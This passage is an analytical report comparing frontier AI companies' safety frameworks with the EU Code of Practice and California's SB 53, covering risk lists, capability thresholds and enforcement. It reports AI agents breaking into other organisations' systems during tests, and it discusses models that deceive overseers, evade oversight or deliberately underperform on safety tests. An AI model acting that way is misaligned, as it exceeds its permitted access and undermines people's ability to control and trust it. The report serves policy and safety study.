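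A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Violations include failing to publish a framework, failing to report a critical safety incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. If Harrow had published its one-in-a-hundred rule and then released Harrow-4 at three in a hundred, it would be in breach. But Harrow could first raise the limit to three in a hundred, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company is also less likely to breach a framework that makes only vague promises.

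For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for each violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of revenue. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company.

### The two risk lists compared

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must cause the harm in one of the ways the law lists.

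| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Not listed |
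| Other crimes | No separate heading | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Unlisted risks | Duty to search for them | No equivalent duty |

The Code and SB 53 define cyberattack risks differently. If a criminal gang directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, the Code's definition covers the attack, but SB 53's cyber clause does not because people are supervising the model.

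The Code and SB 53 are closer on CBRN, but SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's first framework used a similar baseline.

Manipulation is the clearest gap in California's list. The Code would cover a model used to deceive voters on a large scale, but SB 53 might not, because such deception need not kill anyone or damage property. SB 53 does cover an unsupervised model that obtains money by deception, if a single incident causes large enough losses.

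### Whether the laws changed the frameworks

Harmful manipulation is the best test of whether the Code changed which risks companies cover, because few frameworks covered it beforehand and every signatory now has to assess it. Loss of control is a weaker test, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all covered related risks, or planned to, before the Code existed.

Google DeepMind's framework is the strongest evidence that the Code influenced developers' frameworks. Version 3.0 appeared on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code. Unlike the first version, it covers misalignment and all four CBRN domains, and it lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, using the Code's term.

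Google DeepMind does not credit the Code with this choice. The Future of Life Institute, which compared five frameworks with the Code, found that the company attributed its selection of risks to "early research". Developers also commented on drafts of the Code, so the shared term could have come from a developer. The timing and wording make it likely, but not certain, that the Code influenced the company's choice.

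Most of the other signatories had not made the same change by December 2025. That month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the threat models in each framework. Google DeepMind is the only one of the seven companies that had accepted the safety chapter to list manipulation, and NVIDIA is the only one of the other five. xAI's framework, published three weeks after the company announced that it would sign, lists loss of control but not manipulation.

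This is weak evidence against the Code's influence, because several companies had not revised their frameworks since it appeared. OpenAI's version dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May. Anthropic had considered persuasion and decided it was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Both companies could also assess manipulation in documents that only the AI Office sees.

None of the five developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison cites the Code as its reason for including a particular risk. OpenAI comes closest, listing legal and policy mandates among the many things that inform its choice of risks. SB 53 cannot explain the choice of risks in the five framework versions compared, because Newsom signed it after they had all appeared.

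### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission said that developers of the most advanced models must address the Code's four risks and threats to fundamental rights. It did not limit this requirement to signatories, so the Code's list of risks now also describes what the regulator expects of non-signatories such as Meta.

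Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first binding requests for information to 29 August. Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests on similar subjects after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. These may have been the same requests or a second round. By mid-October, the Commission had not announced any findings or penalties.

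The case could also settle whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market. Some lawyers argue that it does not. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* describe claims of public nuisance and violations of consumer protection law. Neither article mentions SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California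 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had found. No court has tested the allegations.

SB 53's definitions may help explain why the state relied on older law. An intrusion that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars of damage is not a catastrophe under the statute. Bonta could still have used SB 53 if he had evidence that OpenAI had broken its own framework or made a materially misleading statement about following it.

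### From industry practice to law and back

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature described publishing frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported enough. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks and to explain how they incorporate the industry's best practices.

The Code also refers to industry practice. It requires a "state-of-the-art" framework and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, meaning what developers of these models accept as the best way to manage the risks. The more developers adopt a method, the stronger the case for treating it as the standard for everyone else.

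In August 2025 METR combined its comparison of companies' frameworks with the Code to produce an example framework that any developer could copy, and in November it added material from SB 53. A key marks which passages come from which law, and the descriptions of the four fixed risks closely follow the Code's wording. METR noted that the text did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements". Two developers that used it would end up with similar frameworks even if neither had examined the risks for itself.

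The laws also make some of these choices harder to reverse. Capability thresholds began as a compromise, but the Code now requires signatories to use them for the four fixed risks. If Harrow found a reliable way to estimate the yearly probability of a disaster, it could use the estimate alongside its tiers but not instead of them. Outside the Code, it would have more freedom but would have to persuade the AI Office that its method satisfied the Act. SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite its thresholds but requires it to keep a framework.

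Rules based on existing practice are less likely to demand something impossible, and they stop a company under commercial pressure from quietly dropping its framework. The Code also leaves room for better methods, with a recital saying that alternatives with equal or better results merit consideration for wider use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. If it does, its mistakes could spread too.

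### Other states and California's next proposals

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since also passed laws on safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act is not simply a copy of SB 53, since it began as a separate bill while SB 53 was still under debate. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted in 2025 that both bills applied only to large frontier developers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

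California may go further than SB 53. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Random Lengths News reported that their central proposal was for the state, "not companies themselves", to set baseline standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and officials could order an emergency shutdown.

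Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Other proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and allow the state to limit that use.

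These are recommendations, and the legislature does not return until 7 December. If it adopts them, California could decide how much uplift is too much instead of asking each company to decide. The state would still need evidence to support its limit, and most of the test results belong to the companies. The panel also wants the state's standards to refer to national and international ones, so California could adopt standards that the industry helped to write.

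## What twelve frameworks have in common

European and Californian law left developers to set their own thresholds, so only their frameworks can show how far the companies agree. METR looked for shared elements in twelve of them, and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored how specific and firm their commitments are. The Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade several of the same documents. The three reviews show that the frameworks have much the same structure but overlap less in the risks they cover, and that vague promises are common even in the best ones.

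### The nine elements

For the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR looked for nine elements in each framework.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
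| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

METR defines each element in a sentence or two, then quotes the passages that it thinks fit the definition. This lets readers check each judgement, but METR doesn't state a rule for how much a passage had to contain. For elicitation, accountability and updating, the definitions require only "intentions", so METR credits xAI with an update policy because xAI intends to publish updates. METR also warns that it may have overlooked some elements.

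A single sentence can be enough for a framework to be counted as having an element, so the counts don't distinguish strong commitments from weak ones. For example, Microsoft and NVIDIA both count as having conditions for halting development. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but, in the passage METR quotes, does not explain when a pause would be necessary.

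The count for capability thresholds may be one too high. METR includes xAI, but the two numerical limits it quotes from xAI's framework concern a model's behavior, not its capabilities. One is the limit on dishonesty described earlier, and the other requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model could be extremely capable and still meet both. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

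Nine of the twelve frameworks fit Bengio and colleagues' if-then description. METR identifies capability thresholds in all nine, and each also has a condition for halting deployment, development or both. Naver's and NVIDIA's frameworks each have a halting condition but no capability threshold to trigger it, and Cohere's has neither.

The three elements that all twelve frameworks share are the least distinctive. Almost any large company could say that its products have safeguards, that someone is responsible for them, and that it will revise its policies. Elicitation, the rarest element on the list, is much more specific to dangerous AI capabilities. When METR compared only three frameworks in August 2024, all three had every element it listed. More companies now have frameworks, but the frameworks are less uniform as a group.

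### Which risks they cover

METR also lists the threat models in each framework. Sorting them into five areas gives these counts:

| Risk area | Frameworks | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | All except Cohere and Naver |
| AI R&D automation | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 3 | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
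| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |

A framework counts as covering a risk if METR's list names that risk, even as an example or as part of a broader category. Naver's framework therefore counts for biological and chemical weapons, which are listed as an example of misuse, but not for cyberattacks, which are not listed. Cohere's framework does not count for cyberattacks because, although its list includes malware, METR notes that the framework focuses on risks to business customers. Including Cohere would raise the cyberattack count to 11.

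Other choices about what to count would also change the totals. The cyberattack total includes Anthropic because METR lists cyberattacks for the company, although Anthropic had only promised to investigate them and had set no threshold. The total for AI R&D automation excludes Meta because it treats automation as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities. The total for misalignment or loss of control would rise from three to five if it included Magic's "autonomous replication and adaptation" and Microsoft's "advanced autonomy". With any of these changes, nearly every framework would still cover attackers who use a model as a weapon, and far fewer would cover harm that a model might cause without an attacker.

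Shared content can also disappear. Autonomous replication, one of four threat models METR identified as shared in August 2024, appeared only in Magic's entry by December 2025. OpenAI had listed it among subjects that needed more research before the company could measure them rigorously.

Companies rarely explain why they leave a risk out. When SaferAI scored them on these explanations, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 got more than 10 per cent. Cohere does explain why it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication; it says the research on them lacks mature methods and clear threat models. Without such reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the ten companies that leave out manipulation judged it unimportant or never examined it closely.

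### How much the risk lists overlap

A simple way to compare two lists is to divide the number of risk areas they share by the number that appear in either:

overlap = areas in both lists ÷ areas in at least one list.

METR does not calculate this. The figures below are new arithmetic, using the five areas in the table above.

- OpenAI and Amazon both cover biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI R&D automation, so their overlap is 3/3, or 100 per cent.
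- OpenAI and Meta share two of the three areas that either covers, which gives 2/3, or 67 per cent.
- Google DeepMind covers all five areas and Meta covers two of them, which gives 2/5, or 40 per cent.

Anthropic, Magic and Microsoft cover the same three areas as OpenAI and Amazon, so five of the twelve lists are identical at this level of detail. The average overlap across all pairs of frameworks is 52 per cent, or 62 per cent without Cohere, which covers none of the five areas.

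The measure compares only the frameworks' headings. OpenAI and Anthropic score 100 per cent even though only OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks. The result also depends on how one divides the risks. Amazon's framework covers all four CBRN domains, while OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical threats. If nuclear and radiological weapons were a separate area, the overlap between the two companies would fall to 75 per cent.

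Two frameworks can also overlap heavily because they omit the same risk. OpenAI and Amazon score 100 per cent partly because neither lists manipulation, and they would score the same even if manipulation turned out to be the most serious danger. Google DeepMind's overlap with Meta is lower because its framework covers more risks, which is not a fault.

### How specific the promises are

SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for meeting the highest possible standard. A statement that a company "may consider" a step scored lower than a commitment to take it. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

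Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere came last with 8. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. The last column of the table below combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion.

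| Group | What it asks | Median | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Does the company look for known and unknown risks, and model how they cause harm? | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Does it define how much risk it accepts, and set measurable thresholds? | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Does it specify safeguards, and check that they work? | 21% | 54% |
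| Risk governance | Does it make clear who decides, who can object and who audits? | 20% | 75% |

SaferAI calls risk analysis and evaluation the weakest group. Risk identification has a slightly lower median, but companies could improve on it more by copying one another. Even the best practices combined score only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

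METR looked for nine elements in each of twelve frameworks and found them in 89 of 108 cases, or 82 per cent. SaferAI's median score was much lower, at 18 per cent. The two results are compatible because METR checked whether a framework contained an element at all, while SaferAI assessed how fully the company had worked it out.

For example, METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but SaferAI gave seven of them zero for internal audit. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. METR credited nine frameworks with stating when or how often the company will test its models, but SaferAI gave seven frameworks 10 per cent or less for the frequency of testing, including at least four of those nine. Many companies name events that prompt a test, such as a new release, without committing to a regular interval.

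Companies are often clearer about how they will decide whether to release a model, such as which executive will make the decision, than about which test results would lead them to refuse. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for their procedures for approving or stopping a model, but eight scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds, usually because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

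Numerical limits on safeguards are even rarer. SaferAI gives a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent as an example of a good limit, much like Harrow's invented rule, and reports that no company has set a measurable limit of this kind. That seems slightly unfair to xAI, which has a measurable limit of one in 20 restricted questions. But xAI's limit applies to a fixed set of questions, and the passage METR quotes does not specify how hard testers must try to get round the model's refusals.

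The frameworks also share weaknesses that METR's list of elements does not cover. No company scored more than 10 per cent for a process to discover new kinds of risk, although the EU Code now requires its signatories to look for them. On measures against loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, and the median score was 6 per cent.

SaferAI gives companies low scores partly because it measures them against industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI itself calls this benchmark aspirational. But a company could reach 54 per cent just by copying its peers, so the field being new cannot explain all of the shortfall.

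A developer could score well for a precise threshold even if it is far too high to be useful. A high score also doesn't show that the company keeps its promises. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite having committed to share them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published its latest *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the experts' grades.

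Reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Of the four companies without a framework, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, but Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for dedicated safety teams, so the grades reflect more than the published documents.

The panel found much the same weaknesses as SaferAI. Companies rarely set numerical thresholds, and few give anyone independent of management the power to stop a release. At OpenAI, for instance, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. But the index only partly confirms SaferAI's findings, because although the panel decided the grades itself, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence.

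Both assessments put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank Google DeepMind and Meta in different orders. SaferAI scores those two only one point apart, which is too little to mean much when the scoring involves so much judgement. It credits Meta with more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, and finds that Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion.

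### Revisions since the comparison

METR's comparison and SaferAI's scores both use version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, because version 3.0 came out too late, in February 2026. Anthropic also published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, which SaferAI did not score because it considered version 2.2 more comprehensive.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute does not date each revision, and some may be older than METR's comparison. For example, it says Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, but both were already in the version METR used. The institute's index does not cover the other seven companies with frameworks.

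Meta's revised framework may cover different risks. METR listed only cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons for Meta, but the institute's July index mentions Meta's "loss-of-control provisions". If Meta now lists loss of control as a threat model and the other lists are unchanged, its overlap with Google DeepMind has risen from 2/5 to 3/5, and its overlap with OpenAI, which does not list that risk, has fallen from 2/3 to 2/4.

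## Where risk lists and thresholds still differ

Meta's revised framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems. The risk lists are therefore more alike than they were in December 2025, but companies that list the same risk can still set different thresholds for it.

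### One test result in five frameworks

In the Harrow-4 example, people with an undergraduate science degree were three times as likely to succeed with the model as with a search engine alone. Suppose the task was to make a known biological weapon, not just plan one, and the model belonged to one of five real companies.

| Company and version | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep or improve existing "ASL-3" protections |
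| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": meaningful help for novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Help for low to medium resourced actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Review of the remaining risk and a safety case before outside release |
| Meta, 2026 | "High risk", before safeguards | Release once safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
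| Microsoft, 2025 | Significant help for people with limited expertise | Safeguards, or a pause if they cannot reduce the risk enough |

Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the volunteers fit its description. The result would change little in practice, because Anthropic already applies the required protections, including filters on questions and answers, access controls for trusted users, and bounties for people who find ways around the filters.

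OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background, so a geologist would fit Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's. The volunteers with biology degrees fit both, and the model reaches OpenAI's High level. These definitions may change because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

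The test alone cannot settle the matter at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a critical level for severe harm and, since April, a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm, N × P × h, shows what is missing. Suppose that 20 people a year attempt an attack and that the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) If a successful attack kills 50 people, the model adds

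20 × 0.002 × 50 = 2

expected deaths a year. If it kills 100,000, the model adds 4,000. The volunteers' results are the same in both cases, but the second looks like a critical level and the first might not reach even the tracked one. Google DeepMind gives no figure for where severe harm begins. OpenAI does: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached "high risk" both in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology. Meta added safeguards, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model.

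Microsoft's threshold follows the novice pattern that the Frontier Model Forum found among its members. Microsoft decides whether a tripling is significant.

All five companies could therefore release the model with strong safeguards. The original example is close to the case most of them had in mind when they wrote their thresholds, and their answers differ more when its details change.

### A more skilled attacker or a new weapon

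Anthropic has a second threshold for models that could help design a new pathogen. A model crosses it if a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic would then extend its protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

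OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and that rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Google DeepMind's two CBRN levels cover only low- to medium-resourced actors. A team with millions of dollars might count as medium-resourced, but a rich state laboratory presumably would not, so a model would not reach either level by helping that laboratory.

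OpenAI's Critical level can also apply to a known weapon. A model reaches that level if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat, using connected laboratory equipment, without human intervention. If Harrow-4 could do that for the science graduate's project, it would move from High to Critical, even though the graduate and the weapon were the same. Anthropic does not make this distinction in its threshold for known weapons.

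These thresholds reflect different views of the main danger. Help to novices matters most if the danger is that many more people could attempt an attack. But if the danger is that a model could give a few capable groups the one rare skill they lack, a company could thoroughly test how much its model helps novices and still miss it.

The companies also disagree about nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind includes them in its CBRN levels, while Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research, without a threshold. It explained that a company cannot fully study the risk on its own because much of the necessary information is classified, and that an attacker would still need fissile material and special equipment.

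### What counts as the baseline

OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. The choice of baseline makes little difference in Harrow's test, where Harrow-4 raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent under either one.

The two baselines could diverge, however, because OpenAI's is fixed at the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's includes any newer technology except generative AI. Suppose a cheap DNA-making machine comes on the market in 2028 and half of the volunteers succeed with it, without any AI. Google DeepMind would credit Harrow-4 only with what it adds to that half, whereas OpenAI's comparison group would not have the machine.

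Anthropic states no baseline for known weapons, but for new ones it suggests comparing against a world with the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, Harrow-4's effect would be a doubling rather than a tripling if 15 per cent of the volunteers had succeeded with a 2023 chatbot. None of the three baselines rises with each new release, so none allows the gradual "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. The companies can still consider rivals' models later, when they choose safeguards.

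Meta's 2025 framework had a stricter test for its highest level. It reserved "critical" for a model that would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, but defined its high and moderate levels by how much uplift a model gives. Harrow-4 would fail the uniqueness test, since one volunteer in ten managed without it. It could also fail because a rival had released an equally helpful model. A Meta model could therefore become far more dangerous and still not count as critical.

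### Misalignment and self-copying

The companies differ more over the risks that need no attacker, and over manipulation.

| | Misalignment or loss of control | Autonomous replication | AI R&D automation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold | Former threshold | Threshold | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Research, with some required safeguards | Research | Two thresholds | Removed in 2025 |
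| Google DeepMind | Tracked level | No separate level | Two critical levels | Exploratory critical level |
| Meta | Thresholds | No separate area | No separate area | No separate area |

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. Such a system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could therefore meet the threshold when it helps train its successor but not when it answers customer inquiries.

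Google DeepMind defines its misalignment level by a model's abilities alone. A model reaches this level when it has enough situational awareness, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The company then reviews the risk periodically and may take steps such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. In September 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* had a separate set of critical levels for misalignment. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI R&D and put this level in the new, lower tier, so the company now treats it as a sign of significant rather than severe risk.

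OpenAI lists several related abilities as research subjects, including deceiving overseers, deliberately doing badly on safety tests, and acting independently for long periods. It says some need better threat models before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others matter mainly because they could undermine safeguards. However, if a model reaches High in any of OpenAI's main categories and testers find that it can undermine its safeguards, the safeguards must withstand that ability. OpenAI therefore has no threshold for misalignment itself, but a model that reached High in cybersecurity and also deceived its overseers would face extra requirements.

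Anthropic and OpenAI have both downgraded autonomous replication in their frameworks, but for different reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its ASL-3 trigger for replication with a checkpoint for further tests, because it had concluded that the abilities originally described did not require ASL-3 protections. OpenAI moved replication to its research list because its threat model for that risk was not mature enough. The similar outcome does not show that the two companies agree, since Anthropic's reason concerns how dangerous the ability is and OpenAI's concerns how well anyone can assess it.

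### When AI research speeds up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI R&D automation, but they measure it differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, accepts that this level is low enough, because models below it are not frightening in this respect.

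OpenAI's Critical level can apply when a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Its example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's threshold can apply when the pace of progress doubles, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. If a generation took 10 weeks, a developer could have crossed Anthropic's threshold while still being well short of OpenAI's.

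The gap between doubling the rate of progress and increasing it fivefold is larger than it looks because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year of ordinary progress, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9²), and at five times the rate it would be about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a criterion that does not depend on speed. OpenAI classifies a superhuman research agent as Critical. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's automation level requires roughly comparable costs, so a system that did the same work at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

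Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026. The July revision made clear that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. OpenAI's High level might already apply in that case, since it describes the help that each researcher receives. Anthropic concedes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

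### Manipulation

Google DeepMind's manipulation level covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe additional harm. The company labels this level exploratory. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

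OpenAI removed the persuasion category because it did not meet the framework's criteria, and said that many of the problems need solutions from society. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political manipulation and its investigations of influence operations. One criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and propaganda that works over months might not meet it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society must respond to persuasive AI but doesn't think this justifies dropping the category. His objection has merit, because a company can test its own models even when it needs help from others to address the risk. OpenAI keeps a threshold for biological attacks, even though they also require public health measures.

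Google DeepMind also recognises that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself. For that reason it avoids very costly security for the model's weights, but it still keeps the level for manipulation in its framework. The two companies therefore appear to disagree more about what a framework is for than about how manipulation works.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Meta's three current areas also leave out manipulation, so the two omissions may partly reflect the same reasoning and should not count as two fully separate judgements that the risk is minor.

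### Scores, judgement and particular uses

In the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, a few developers set some numerical thresholds where the others described theirs in words. xAI set numerical limits on dishonesty and on answers to restricted questions. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to develop full tests for dangerous abilities once a model solved more than half the problems on a public coding benchmark.

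Outsiders can check a numerical limit like this far more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance". But the limit is only useful if the benchmark tracks the danger. Magic's benchmark measured general coding ability, so ordinary commercial progress could push a model past the limit, while a model with modest coding skills and extensive knowledge of biology might stay below it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning fixed tests in October 2024, saying they might miss new risks or be more cautious than the real threshold required. It replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold.

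In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI R&D, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI combines the two approaches. It sets pass marks in advance for automated tests, but its Safety Advisory Group also weighs the rest of the evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a new model.

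"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may matter as much as the wording of the threshold. Suppose that Harrow's test included only 20 people and the result was suggestive but uncertain. A developer that waits for proof of danger would release the model without new safeguards, while one that must rule out the danger would add them. A vague threshold can therefore be safer than a precise one if the developer must rule out the danger rather than wait for proof of it. But the developer still decides what is enough to rule out a danger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, makes the related criticism that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

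Cohere and NVIDIA, which had no capability thresholds in METR's comparison, focus more on particular uses. A model that is harmless when it sorts invoices may be dangerous when it controls machinery, and a supplier that knows its customers can plan for this. The approach works less well for a general model that many people can adapt, because the developer cannot list all its uses in advance. It also would not give a clear result on the science graduates test, because making weapons is not an intended use of the model.

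### Models that stay inside the company

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, particularly if it does research or has access to internal systems. Once a model has reached one of Google DeepMind's levels for misalignment or AI R&D, the company requires a review before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. It does not require this review for the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent employees from misusing those abilities.

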